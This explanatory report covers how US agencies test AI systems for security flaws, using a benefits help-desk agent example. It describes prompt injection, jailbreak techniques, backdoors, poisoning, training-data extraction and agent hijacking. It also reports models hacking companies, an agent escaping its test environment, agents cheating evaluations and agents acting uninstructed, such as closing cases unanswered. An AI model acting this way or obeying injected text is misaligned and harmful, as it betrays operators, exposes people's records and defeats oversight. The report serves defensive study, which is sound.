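# How US federal testing looks for AI vulnerabilities that conventional threat models miss

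## Threat models and the federal bodies that test AI

Several US government agencies test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for security weaknesses. Most of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, a language model produces only text, but developers now often connect one to software that lets it use tools, such as a web browser or a database, and take actions over several steps. This combination is called an AI agent.

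AI systems can have the same weaknesses as any software, such as weak passwords, unpatched servers and coding errors, but they also have some with no close counterpart in older programs. An attacker can hide instructions in a document that an agent will read, or tamper with the data from which a model learns. An agent can also do damage during an ordinary task without being told to. Security engineers use a standard method, threat modelling, to work out what could go wrong with a system. Federal testers have added tests for AI largely because threat modelling, as engineers usually apply it, relies on assumptions about software that language models do not always meet.

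### How an analyst builds a threat model

A threat model is a structured account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and which parts of it the designers trust. Ideally, engineers write one while they can still change the design.

The analyst first identifies the assets, which are the data, money, services or reputation that an attacker could damage or steal. The analyst then draws a diagram of the system that shows the people and outside systems that interact with it, the programs that process data, the places that store data, and arrows for the data moving between them. Next, the analyst marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass from a less trusted part to a more trusted one and where the system should therefore check them. A bank website's login page is on a trust boundary because anyone can type into it but only customers should get past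 it.

Then the analyst goes through the diagram piece by piece and lists the threats. Many analysts use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg drew up at Microsoft in 1999. The letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each threat, the analyst picks a control, removes the feature that creates the threat, or accepts the threat. Finally, someone tests the controls, preferably by attacking them. If a control fails, the analyst goes back to the diagram.

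### An example: the help-desk agent

Suppose a federal agency that pays benefits uses an AI agent to answer emailed questions from the public. The agent reads each email, queries a records database for the sender's case, and sends a reply. Before each email, the language model receives standing instructions, written by the agency's staff, to answer questions about the status of a claim and never to reveal one person's record to another.

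The most valuable assets here are the records, which the agency has to keep secret and correct. The agent's database account is another, since whoever controls it can read what the agent can. So is the agency's email address, since people tend to believe and obey messages from a government office. The service itself is also an asset, because claimants lose out if nobody answers them.

An email arrives over the internet at the agency's mail server, which passes it to the agency's software. The software adds the message to the standing instructions and sends the combined text to the language model. The model writes either a lookup request or a draft reply. For a lookup, the software queries the database and returns the record to the model. When the reply is ready, the software passes it to the mail server, which sends it out. Each step leaves an entry in a log.

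An analyst would mark one trust boundary where mail enters from the internet and another between the agent's software and the database, because the database holds everybody's records and the agent needs only one at a time. If an outside company hosts the language model, the analyst would mark a third where the model's output comes back into the agency's network. Replies cross the first boundary on their way out, so a filter on them would look for leaks, not attacks. Applying STRIDE then gives something like the following.

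| Threat | Meaning | At the help desk | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone else | A stranger writes in under a claimant's name and asks for the file | Require a login before releasing any record | Send forged mail and see what comes back |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder alters a payment record through the agent's account | Give that account read-only access | Try to write to the database from the account |
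| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record proves it | An employee changes the agent's settings and later denies it | Keep logs that staff cannot edit | Change a setting, then try to erase the trace |
| Information disclosure | Exposing data to someone with no right to it | A reply contains another claimant's record | Limit each lookup to the verified sender's case | Ask for a neighbour's file |
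| Denial of service | Making the service unavailable | A flood of email stops the desk from answering | Cap the number of messages per sender | Send a flood to a copy of the system |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights the attacker should not have | A malformed attachment exploits a bug in the mail software and opens the way to the database | Patch the software and run it under an account of its own | Feed it thousands of malformed files |

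All of this is worth doing whether or not the help desk uses AI. The entry on information disclosure also shows that a control's effectiveness depends heavily on where it is enforced. If the rule about other people's records exists only in the standing instructions, it works only as long as the model follows it, but a database that refuses any lookup outside the verified sender's case enforces the rule whatever the model writes.

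In this table, the analyst has not examined the agent itself. The analyst has treated the body of an email as data and assumed that the agent does what its operators set it up to do. Those assumptions were reasonable for an older help-desk program, in which a programmer wrote every rule. A language model, however, receives the agency's instructions and the stranger's email as one run of text, and no control in the table ensures that it will act only on the agency's instructions. An analyst can add that threat under STRIDE, and one who has heard of it should. But analysts use the checklist to ask questions about the parts on the diagram, and they ask few about a part that everyone trusts.

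### Three questions that tests can ask

Federal tests of AI ask three questions. They are easy to run together, because testers may put all of them to the same model.

One question is whether someone can attack the AI system itself. The attacker might be a stranger who hides instructions in an email to the help desk, or someone who put altered examples into the training data long before the agency bought the model. The tester plays the attacker and counts how often the attack works.

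Testers check whether someone could use the AI system to attack others. For example, an attacker might use the model behind the help desk to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write the program that exploits it. In a capability test, a tester gives the model a hacking task and records whether it succeeds. The agency has no reason to include such attacks in its threat model for the help desk, but the hospital does have to change its own, since it may now face more attackers, and more skilled ones.

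An AI system might act harmfully without instruction. A help-desk agent under orders to clear a backlog, for example, could close cases without answering them. This is hard to analyze with a method that starts by identifying the attacker, because nobody attacked the agent or asked for that result. More serious examples came to light in the summer of 2026. The AI developer Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, according to the Reuters article *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). Shortly before, OpenAI had reported that one of its agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company.

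A good result on one question is weak evidence of a good result on the others. For example, a model may obey or ignore instructions hidden in a stranger's email whether or not it is good at hacking. But an agent's skills and permissions limit the harm it can do, so hijacking or straying from the task is more dangerous when the model can break into computers. The break-ins of 2026 are therefore relevant to both capability and uninstructed action.

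Testers are particularly interested in systemic vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that come from how AI systems are built or combined and so recur across products. The mixing of instructions and email in one run of text is systemic because any product that feeds outside text to a language model in the same way has a version of the problem, and fixing one product does not fix the others. By contrast, the bug in the help desk's mail software is an ordinary vulnerability, which ends once the vendor issues a patch and the agency installs it. For a government with many agencies buying similar products, a test that exposes a systemic weakness is useful well beyond the product tested. The result is also harder to interpret, because the tester has to show that the weakness recurs and is not a quirk of one model.

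### The NIST centre and its changes of name

No single federal body answers all three questions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes more about its methods than the others do. It is part of the Commerce Department and develops measurement techniques and voluntary standards. NIST houses a testing centre, which has had three names in three years, and maintains a taxonomy of attacks on AI.

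The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, the government announced it in November 2023 at a UK summit on AI safety and gave it an initial budget of $10 million. President Biden had signed a broad executive order on safe and trustworthy AI on 30 October 2023, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, but the institute continued. NIST had also set a useful precedent through agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every leading developer.

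In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented the change as a turn away from regulation and towards innovation, and the new name dropped the word "safety". The new mandate still centred on testing. CAISI was to be industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. It would help write guidelines for securing AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model that appear only when a chosen trigger is present. CAISI was also to guard against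 burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, which has little to do with testing.

The third name followed from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. The order directs executive departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Newsweek's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reports that the order defines SI using the definition of AI already in the US Code: a machine-based system that can, for objectives that humans have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The term therefore covers spam filters as well as the most advanced models, whereas outside government "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every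 field.

A document on "SI security" from November 2026 concerns the same technology as one on "AI security" from August. The law firm Wiley writes in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording unless someone amends them, and that the president's science adviser has to propose a new statutory definition. "SI" could therefore come to mean something different from "AI". For now usage is mixed, and Newsweek found both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments in December.

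NIST announced in *Super intelligence*, its main page on the subject, that it was adopting the term, and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center's work did not change. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

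The mandate covers the three questions unevenly. It is clearest on the use of AI to attack others, which it addresses through evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risk. The security guidelines and the search for vulnerabilities cover attacks on AI systems, although the list ties that search to "adversaries'" systems. The 2025 Commerce statement had been broader, covering weaknesses in both US and foreign systems. The list has no separate item for harm that an American model causes without being instructed to. In practice, the centre has gone somewhat beyond the list. It recently produced a research note on agents that cheat in evaluations, and NIST has published CAISI's advice on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of models.

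### Other agencies with a part in testing

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War. It collects foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Since June 2026 it has also had the final say on which AI models are considered dangerously capable at hacking. According to a Congressional Research Service summary, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the NSA to work with industry through its AI Security Center, alongside the Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence, to protect data centres and advanced AI. This work could include joint testing.

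The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. If the help-desk agent belonged to a civilian agency, CISA could issue binding directives about the network around it. CISA also has a role in a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. DARPA (the Defense Department's research arm), IARPA (the intelligence agencies' research arm) and the Energy Department's national laboratories support longer-term work on how to attack, defend and examine AI systems.

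### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, brought the NSA into the testing of commercial AI models. Its third section, published in the Federal Register under the title *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the present system for testing models before release. The section set a 60-day deadline for the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security acting through the director of CISA. It included NIST only as one of the bodies they had to consult.

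Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers can score and compare models. The officials also had to set a threshold past which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. The government is to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order defines a covered frontier model only by this procedure, and the threshold is not public.

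The second task was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure before the wider release. The order sets conditions on the government's access, including confidentiality, protection against insiders and respect for intellectual property.

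The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release. A developer planning to give a model to a group of banks on 31 October could open it to the government on 1 October and sell it to the public some weeks after the banks have it. Testers could then have more than a month before the public release, if the developer lets them continue. But because the wording is "up to" 30 days, a developer that offers only one week also complies. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft specified 90 days.

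The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. A developer may therefore skip the process, and under this section the government cannot hold back a model that scores badly. The clause does not rule out the government compelling developers in other ways. Congress could pass a licensing law, and the Congressional Research Service mentions in a briefing that the administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. The Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

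Of the three questions, section 3 addresses the use of AI to attack others. The benchmark measures how well a model hacks, and need not test whether the model would follow a stranger's instructions in an email or whether it contains a backdoor. A small model that is easy to hijack could be used by a thousand help desks without coming near the threshold. Government testers with 30 days of access may also look for these vulnerabilities, but the order does not require it.

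The officials met their deadline of 1 August. A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was final, and Anthropic received an invitation to discuss the tests at the White House the next day. Rozen noted that the official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or which metrics it would use. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House had also not disclosed the document or when companies would start using it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not identify who had seen the framework. CBS News reported on 10 September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, that the administration had still not released it.

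There are decent reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Developers could train a model on published tasks or teach it to fail them, and a detailed hacking test might help hackers somewhat. But the order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process, and these reasons are much weaker for the framework, which describes what companies and agencies agree to do. Without seeing the framework, an outsider cannot tell how long testers usually have with a model, whether they test anything besides hacking skill, or what happens after a worrying result.

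## Classes of AI vulnerability and the assumptions they break

The help desk's threat model omits the language model at the centre of the system, and an analyst who wants to add it needs to know how such models fail. NIST's catalogue *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data and describes the defences against each. It leaves ordinary attacks on the computers around a model to older catalogues, and it excludes failures that involve no attacker, such as inaccuracy.

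NIST had published an earlier version in January 2024. When it released the March 2025 edition, NIST said that the part on generative AI, which produces text or images, had been reorganised and that an index of attacks had been added. That edition's section on the security of agents is two paragraphs long. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) found a similar weakness in two other catalogues, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10. Cisco is a vendor with its own framework to promote, but the gap it described was real. On 9 November 2026 five of the six NIST authors released a draft of the next edition, Hamin and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), open for comment until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on agents, with a new index of attacks on them beside the general one.

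The 2025 index organizes attacks first by the attacker's goal, which may be to stop a system from working, make it do the wrong thing, extract secrets from it or, with generative AI, get around the developer's restrictions. One technique can serve several goals, so indirect prompt injection appears in three places under a single number, NISTAML.015. An analyst can use the index much like STRIDE, by picking a harm and looking up the ways to cause it.

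A catalogue of this kind shows what could go wrong but is poor evidence of how often it does. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a very large research literature, with more than 11,000 papers on one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and an entry may rest on a real fraud or on a single laboratory demonstration. They count few attacks outside the laboratory and do not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept. An analyst can therefore use the taxonomy to decide what to ask, but needs other sources to estimate how likely an attack is.

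### Inputs altered to fool a model

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model misreads it, often so slightly that a person would not notice. Suppose a classifier *f* assigns a photograph *x* to a category, and the attacker wants it to choose category *t* instead. In a standard version of the attack, the attacker looks for the smallest change *δ* that works:

minimise ‖*δ*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*

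Here ‖*δ*‖₂ is the size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. An attacker who has the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, can calculate how a change in each pixel would move the score for *t*, adjust the pixels accordingly, and repeat until the label flips. An attacker without the weights can send altered pictures to the model and use its outputs to guide further changes. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and try the altered picture on the real target, which can work because different models learn similar boundaries between categories.

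Security engineers usually assume that a flaw is in the code, where a programmer can patch it. An evasion attack can work even when every line of code is correct, because it exploits a weakness in the decision boundary that the model learned. This weakness may arise because the model relies on patterns in the data that people do not perceive. Developers can add altered images with the right labels to the training data, but this usually makes the model less accurate on normal images. Some other defences have mathematical guarantees, but these cover only limited changes to the input or require too much computation for large models.

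Many defences have failed soon after publication. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that broke 13 of them using adaptive attacks, which are designed or revised against the particular defence under test. Standard attacks alone are therefore a fairly weak test of a defence.

Attackers could use evasion against the help desk's login if claimants prove their identity by sending a photograph to a face-recognition service. ID.me, which provided such a service to several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

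None of this required the optimisation above. In another case, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by simple means such as cropping and blurring. The ID.me figure counts only attempts, so it is good evidence that people try to fool these systems but weak evidence of how often they succeed.

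### Tampered training data and models from suppliers

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change how the model behaves. In the crudest version, the attacker adds wrongly labelled examples until the model performs badly overall, and the developer usually notices because accuracy falls. A more careful attacker changes the model's answers only on a few chosen inputs.

A backdoor is even harder to notice. The attacker adds a trigger to some training examples and pairs it with the answer they want, so the model learns to connect the two. Researchers showed this with image classifiers in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training pictures and changing their labels. The trained model then gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. With a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase that switches off the developer's restrictions.

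Attackers can reach training data because developers need so much that they collect much of it from the open web. By one estimate, a model with 520 billion weights would need about 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a listed domain and replace its content before the next developer downloads it. A developer can detect the change if the dataset's publisher also supplies cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the original content. Hashes do not help if the attacker altered the page before the publisher made the list.

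Vassilev and colleagues describe only a handful of poisoning attacks outside the laboratory, since an attacker needs some influence over training. Users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within 24 hours of its release on Twitter in 2016. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Others submitted variants of a ransomware program to VirusTotal, a service that identifies malicious files, so that it would misclassify them. In each case, the operator was updating the system with material outsiders sent in. The help desk would be similarly exposed if the agency retrained its model on incoming email.

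Most agencies will buy models rather than train them, which exposes them to supply-chain attacks. An attacker can publish a model that already contains a backdoor, and in some experiments the backdoor has survived further training by the customer. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a model that appears harmless at full precision but becomes harmful after quantisation, the common practice of storing weights at lower precision to make a model cheaper to run. A customer who tested only the full-precision version would miss the harmful behaviour.

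Conventional threat models assume that inspecting a component reveals its origin and what went into it. An auditor can often read an open program's source code to look for planted flaws, but nobody can yet read a model's weights in the same way. A digital signature can confirm that the file came unaltered from the vendor, but the vendor may not know who wrote the web pages in its training data. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers treat the model as an untrusted component and limit the damage its output can do, a conventional remedy that does not depend on finding a backdoor.

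### Private data in a model's weights

If the agency trains its model on old correspondence, deleting a letter from the database does not remove it from the model. Training reduces the model's loss, a measure of its error, on the examples it learns from. In an attack called membership inference, someone who already has a letter checks whether the model's loss on it is unusually low. If it is, the letter was probably in the training data. This can be harmful even when the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if the training data is a set of disability claims, knowing that a person's data is in it reveals that they made a claim.

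An attacker can also get a model to reproduce what it has memorised, for example by supplying the beginning of a passage and letting the model continue. This works better the more the attacker already knows. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by starting from a single sentence and feeding each continuation back in. In other experiments, simple requests, such as asking for all the sentences in the conversation, extracted more than 60 per cent of the standing instructions from some models. The help desk's instructions should therefore contain nothing the agency needs to keep secret.

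Privacy attacks, like evasion, undermine the assumption that a flaw has a specific location. An engineer can delete a leaked file or fix the permission that exposed it, but a letter that a model has memorised isn't stored in one identifiable place in the weights. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without it. Approximate "unlearning" methods take less computation, but attackers have recovered supposedly unlearned data from models treated with some of them.

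Differential privacy offers a firmer guarantee. A training method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record and any set of outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

When ε is close to zero, the result is almost equally likely with or without that person's record, so it reveals little about them. But a small ε usually makes the model less accurate, and people often choose large values. The 2020 US Census used 19.61, which allows the two probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million. The actual leakage may be much lower, because the formula describes a worst case. Testers can estimate it by planting invented records in the training data and checking whether the model reveals them.

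### Attacks through the text a model reads

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker is the user. Jailbreaks, a closely related kind of attack, try to get round restrictions on a model's output. Many exploit a conflict between following instructions and refusing harmful requests, both of which training encourages. An attacker might tell the model to play a character who never refuses, or to begin its answer with "Sure". Other jailbreaks put the request in a form the model understands but its safety training did not cover, such as a rare language or a simple code. Attackers can also use software to search for strings of characters that get round the restrictions. Some strings found on a model with public weights also work on models that outsiders can reach only through a vendor's service.

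These attacks are hard to test for partly because the same input does not always give the same output. Developers usually set a language model to sample at random from likely next words. Suppose an email has a 2 per cent chance of getting a forbidden reply. A tester who sends it once will probably see a refusal, but an attacker who sends it 100 times has an 87 per cent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Vassilev and colleagues warn that evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, money or luck can find.

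Indirect prompt injection is the same kind of text, placed in material the model reads, such as a web page, document or email. The attacker needs no account and may never access the system directly. An email to the help desk is a borderline case, since its sender is in a sense a user, but it is better classed as indirect because the agency runs the agent and sets its task. An attacker might put the instructions in white text on a white page, encode them, or use a short message that sends the agent to a website containing the rest.

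Prompt injection breaks the assumption that a program can tell instructions from data. Vassilev and colleagues compare it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects something like a name. Programmers can reliably prevent that attack by sending the command and the name to the database separately, but a language model has no such separation. Developers can reduce the risk by marking outside text as untrusted and training the model to give it less authority, though neither measure gives full protection. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to assume that injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted material.

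At the help desk, an email with injected instructions could direct the agent to reveal another person's record, give claimants false information, or complete a long, pointless task before answering. The original threat model's defense against denial of service was a cap on messages from each sender, which doesn't stop a single message from using a lot of computation. Researchers have also described an email that instructs an agent to forward the email to everyone in an address book, so that the injection spreads like a computer worm.

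### Agents with the rights of an insider

Whenever an agent uses a tool, the result becomes part of the model's next input. Each result gives an attacker another chance to insert text, and an attacker who succeeds can use the agent's tools. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions for the attacker, such as running malicious code or stealing private files.

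Conventional threat models tend to assume the attacker is outside the system. The help desk's analyst, for example, marked a trust boundary where mail arrives and focused on keeping strangers from crossing it. But a hijacked agent is already inside, with a valid database account and the agency's email address. When NIST asked for advice on securing agents, the telecommunications company Ericsson described them as "new insiders", according to the Technology Policy Institute's summary of the responses, *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Banks and intelligence agencies have long worried about disloyal employees, but an agent is an unusual insider because a stranger can change its conduct with an email.

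NIST's 2025 taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it excludes an agent that closes unanswered cases to clear a backlog. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) begins to fill this gap by defining a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits on their task or human oversight of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but they may also apply to those that deploy them.

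### What the help desk's threat model missed

The table sets each class against the controls and tests that the analyst had already chosen.

| Class | Assumption that fails | What the help desk had | What the threat model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A flaw has a location in code, where a programmer can patch it | A login before any record goes out | The face check behind the login can accept the wrong person without any bug in its code |
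| Data poisoning | Inspecting a component reveals its origin and what went into it | Read-only access, to stop changes to payment records | Someone may have changed the text from which the model learned |
| Supply-chain attack | Inspecting a component reveals its origin and what went into it | Patches for the mail software | A purchased model can contain a backdoor that no patch addresses |
| Privacy attack | A flaw has a location in code, where a programmer can patch it | Lookups limited to the verified sender's case | A model trained on old letters can repeat them without a lookup |
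| Direct prompt injection | The same input gives the same output | A test that asks for a neighbour's file | One refusal is weak evidence about the next attempt |
| Indirect prompt injection | A program can tell instructions from data | A trust boundary where mail arrives | A harmless-looking message can redirect the agent |
| Agent hijacking and uninstructed action | The attacker is outside the system | Defences that face the internet | The agent already has an account and a trusted address |

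Several of the old controls remain useful, especially the database's limit on lookups and the agent's read-only access, which hold even if an attacker has hijacked the agent. The Technology Policy Institute reports that Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike asked for at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules. Such a layer cannot stop an agent from misusing rights it needs for its job. For instance, a help-desk agent must be able to send replies, so a hijacked one can send false replies.

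### CISA's case for ordinary software testing

Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it as an adversary would. In late 2024 two CISA officials, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa, argued in *AI Red Teaming* that red teaming of AI belongs within the established process for testing software, known as test, evaluation, validation and verification, and does not need a new discipline. People have used that process for more than four decades, and Spring and Bawa think AI specialists should build on it instead of "reinventing the wheel".

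They point out that ordinary software already has the features that supposedly set AI apart. It can kill people, as flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, did in the 1980s. The flaw was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are often unpredictable and hard to reproduce, so engineers were dealing with inconsistent behaviour long before language models. Small changes in input can also have enormous effects. In 2021 researchers found a flaw in the popular web server NGINX that could let an attacker take control of a machine by changing a byte or so of network traffic. Nor is unprovable behaviour peculiar to AI, since Rice's theorem rules out a general method for proving non-trivial properties of programs in advance. (For AI in particular, NIST (2026) has since announced a proof that it takes to support continuous monitoring and updating.)

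Every assumption in the table had already failed somewhere in ordinary software, so even before AI, a good analyst would not have relied completely on any of the five. SQL injection makes a database treat data as instructions. Race conditions make the same input give different outputs. Many companies run closed programs whose code they cannot inspect, and employees sometimes turn on their employers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes et al., 2025) adds examples of flaws that nobody can fully patch: Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks. Engineers manage these flaws by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence.

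A single team that tests the help desk's mail server, database and model can follow an attack from one to the next. Two teams could each approve their own part and miss the route between them, and the agency would pay for two processes.

But a precedent shows only that a type of flaw is not new, and the flaw may still be much more common or harder to fix in AI. The NGINX bug had a patch. Race conditions are hard to find, but a programmer who finds one can usually correct it. Researchers have studied adversarial images for more than a decade with little progress on a general fix, according to Sinha and colleagues. SQL injection is perhaps the most telling comparison, because programmers solved it by separating commands from data, and nobody has found an equally reliable way to do that for a language model. Spring and Bawa accept that AI requires "some adaptation" but do not say what, and they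 do not discuss prompt injection or backdoors.

### The case for testing whole systems

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, want AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams to merge. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red teaming. None of the cybersecurity papers described an attack on an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. Published papers may not reflect what working teams do, since companies and agencies keep many results private. Still, a real attacker would use the easiest route, and neither group was covering all of them.

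The paper argues that each side has something to learn. AI teams often attack a model without specifying who would attack it in practice, or whether that attacker could get the same result more easily. A common example is a jailbreak that extracts instructions available through a web search. AI teams also tend to lack rules of engagement, an agreement on what testers may do and how they will report it. Poor coordination can leave other companies exposed. After researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data, OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

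Cybersecurity teams need ways to test behaviour that varies, look for rare failures, and report weaknesses that have no patch. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and recording each working attack as a separate vulnerability, as existing registers of software flaws distinguish a type of error from one occurrence of it. At the help desk, "follows instructions in email" would be the class, and an email that gets a particular version of the agent to disclose a record would be one vulnerability within it. Blocking that email would not stop the agent from following instructions in others.

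*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes widening testing further. It distinguishes red teaming of the model from red teaming of the system. System red teaming should run from the first idea for a product through design, data, development, deployment and maintenance to retirement, and should involve lawyers, managers and subject specialists as well as engineers. Before anyone built the help desk, such a team would ask whether the agency needs AI to answer these emails at all. Later it might ask whether staff would rely on the agent too heavily to notice its mistakes.

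Asking questions like these can remove a vulnerability altogether. If the agency decides that its agent will only explain the rules for benefits, it can leave out the database connection, so a hijacked agent would have no records to steal. The proposal's weakness is its breadth. A team can test whether an attack on a model works, and another team can repeat the test, but it is much harder to judge when a team has examined a product's whole social setting well enough. Majumdar and colleagues argue from experience in cybersecurity and from systems theory, but an agency with limited money would still have to decide where to stop.

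### Method and the list of threats

These authors disagree less about how to test AI than their titles might suggest. Spring and Bawa want AI tested under the existing software process. Sinha and colleagues also want to keep the existing institutions, and they compare AI to the internet and cloud services, which cybersecurity teams absorbed. Majumdar and colleagues also tell AI testers to draw on decades of security practice, but they want the work to start earlier and include more people. Supporters of the opposing view, which Sinha and colleagues describe and reject, want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate reward programmes for finding them, because they think rules made for software would hold the new field back.

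The gap in conventional threat models is in the threats they list. Spring and Bawa argue that the features that worry people about AI were always present in software, which makes a new list seem less urgent. Sinha and colleagues think AI requires new threat models as well as new techniques. They include the possibility that "the software itself is presented as the adversary", though in 2025 they judged that such systems appeared to pose very little risk. Majumdar and colleagues add harms from how people and institutions use a system, which security teams have often regarded as someone else's responsibility.

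CISA has since changed its view of what might attack a system, but not its view of the method. The October 2026 practices it wrote with NIST and the NSA build explicitly on existing cybersecurity guidance, which is consistent with Spring and Bawa's position. But the agencies also state that incidents with agents introduce "novel considerations", mainly because the systems act on their own and are good at hacking. An agency that accepts this position can keep its diagram, its trust boundaries and its habit of testing every control, but it has to add the agent to its list of possible attackers.

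## Mathematical limits on what testing can show

A tester can send the help-desk agent only a tiny fraction of the emails it might receive. If 3,000 emails drawn at random from ordinary traffic produce no forbidden reply, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one ordinary email in 1,000 would produce one. But attackers do not write ordinary emails, so this result is poor evidence of how the agent would respond to an attack.

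Some officials and researchers have used mathematics to argue that no amount of testing could close this gap. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a proof that, by its account, no fixed set of guardrails on an AI system can withstand every adversarial prompt. Spring and Bawa's case for testing AI as ordinary software relies partly on an older theorem about programs in general. In 2022 four computer scientists proved that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor in some models from any efficient inspection. That result matters most to an agency that buys its models.

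### The proof NIST announced

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST scientist and the lead author of the agency's taxonomy of attacks, posted his proof in December 2025, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts from a policy, the operator's rules about which prompts to accept. The paper calls a system aligned if it processes the acceptable prompts and blocks the rest, and secure if attackers cannot force it to do otherwise.

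He models the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*. The checker returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* is a valid proof of it. He first assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and unlimited prompt length. The policy then blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by putting harmless text in front of it.

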